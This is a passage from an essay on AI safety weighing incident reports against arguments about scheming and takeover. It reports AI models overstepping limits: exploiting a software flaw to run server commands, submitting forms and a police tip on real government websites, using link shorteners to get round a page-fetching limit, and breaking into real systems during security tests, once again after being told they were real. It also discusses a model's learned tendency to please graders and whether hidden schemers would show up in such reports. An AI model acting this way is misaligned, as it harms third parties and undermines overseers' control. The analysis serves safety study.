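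But the researchers also did what Barak says people can do: they found a hidden tendency in a model far too weak to threaten humanity, measured it, and watched it grow over a training run. They didn't have to rely on the model to reveal its reasons. This matters because in a more ordinary test, where researchers told gpt-5.5 what the grader and the users each wanted, the model treated the contrast as a test and sided with the users.

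Safety training might have reduced the effect, so we can't assume the numbers hold for the o3 that customers used. The study also can't show what a model that tries to please graders does when nobody is grading. It might keep acting the same way out of habit, behave erratically, or try to seize control of whatever produces its rewards, and only the last looks much like takeover.

### Claude on real websites

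Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes failures outside the laboratory. During tests and the company's own use, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

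Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the incidents it had reported in July and September. In those incidents, models including Mythos 5 broke into real systems during security tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

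Like OpenAI's failures that summer, these break-ins fit Barak's prediction. The models also didn't behave like patient schemers. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given and never tried to hide what they had done or work with other agents. In some cases they tried to stop the task.

That is reassuring about those models, but we would also expect it in Greenblatt's scenario. If some AIs hide and others don't, most of the incident reports will come from the ones that don't. We therefore can't use the reports to determine whether any current model is above X.

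Anthropic edited the record of one break-in to make it clearer that the systems were real, and gave it back to Mythos 5. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and attacked anyway. In that case, a simulated test would have been a good guide to the model's bad behaviour on real systems. We would expect a scheming model to behave differently in a test than on real systems.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. In Carlsmith's terms this is option control, and it works well on a model that needs a connection the company can cut. But it doesn't teach developers how to build an AI that has the connection and leaves the police website alone. They would need to know how to do that for an AI able to defeat humanity, because it would have options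 that nobody could take away.

According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have also paused some training and released some models more slowly, or to selected partners first, "but neither is stopping". A year earlier, a commenter had told Barak that people could already see the failures growing and were answering them with "one-off patches", but Barak had promised only that people would have the chance to do better.
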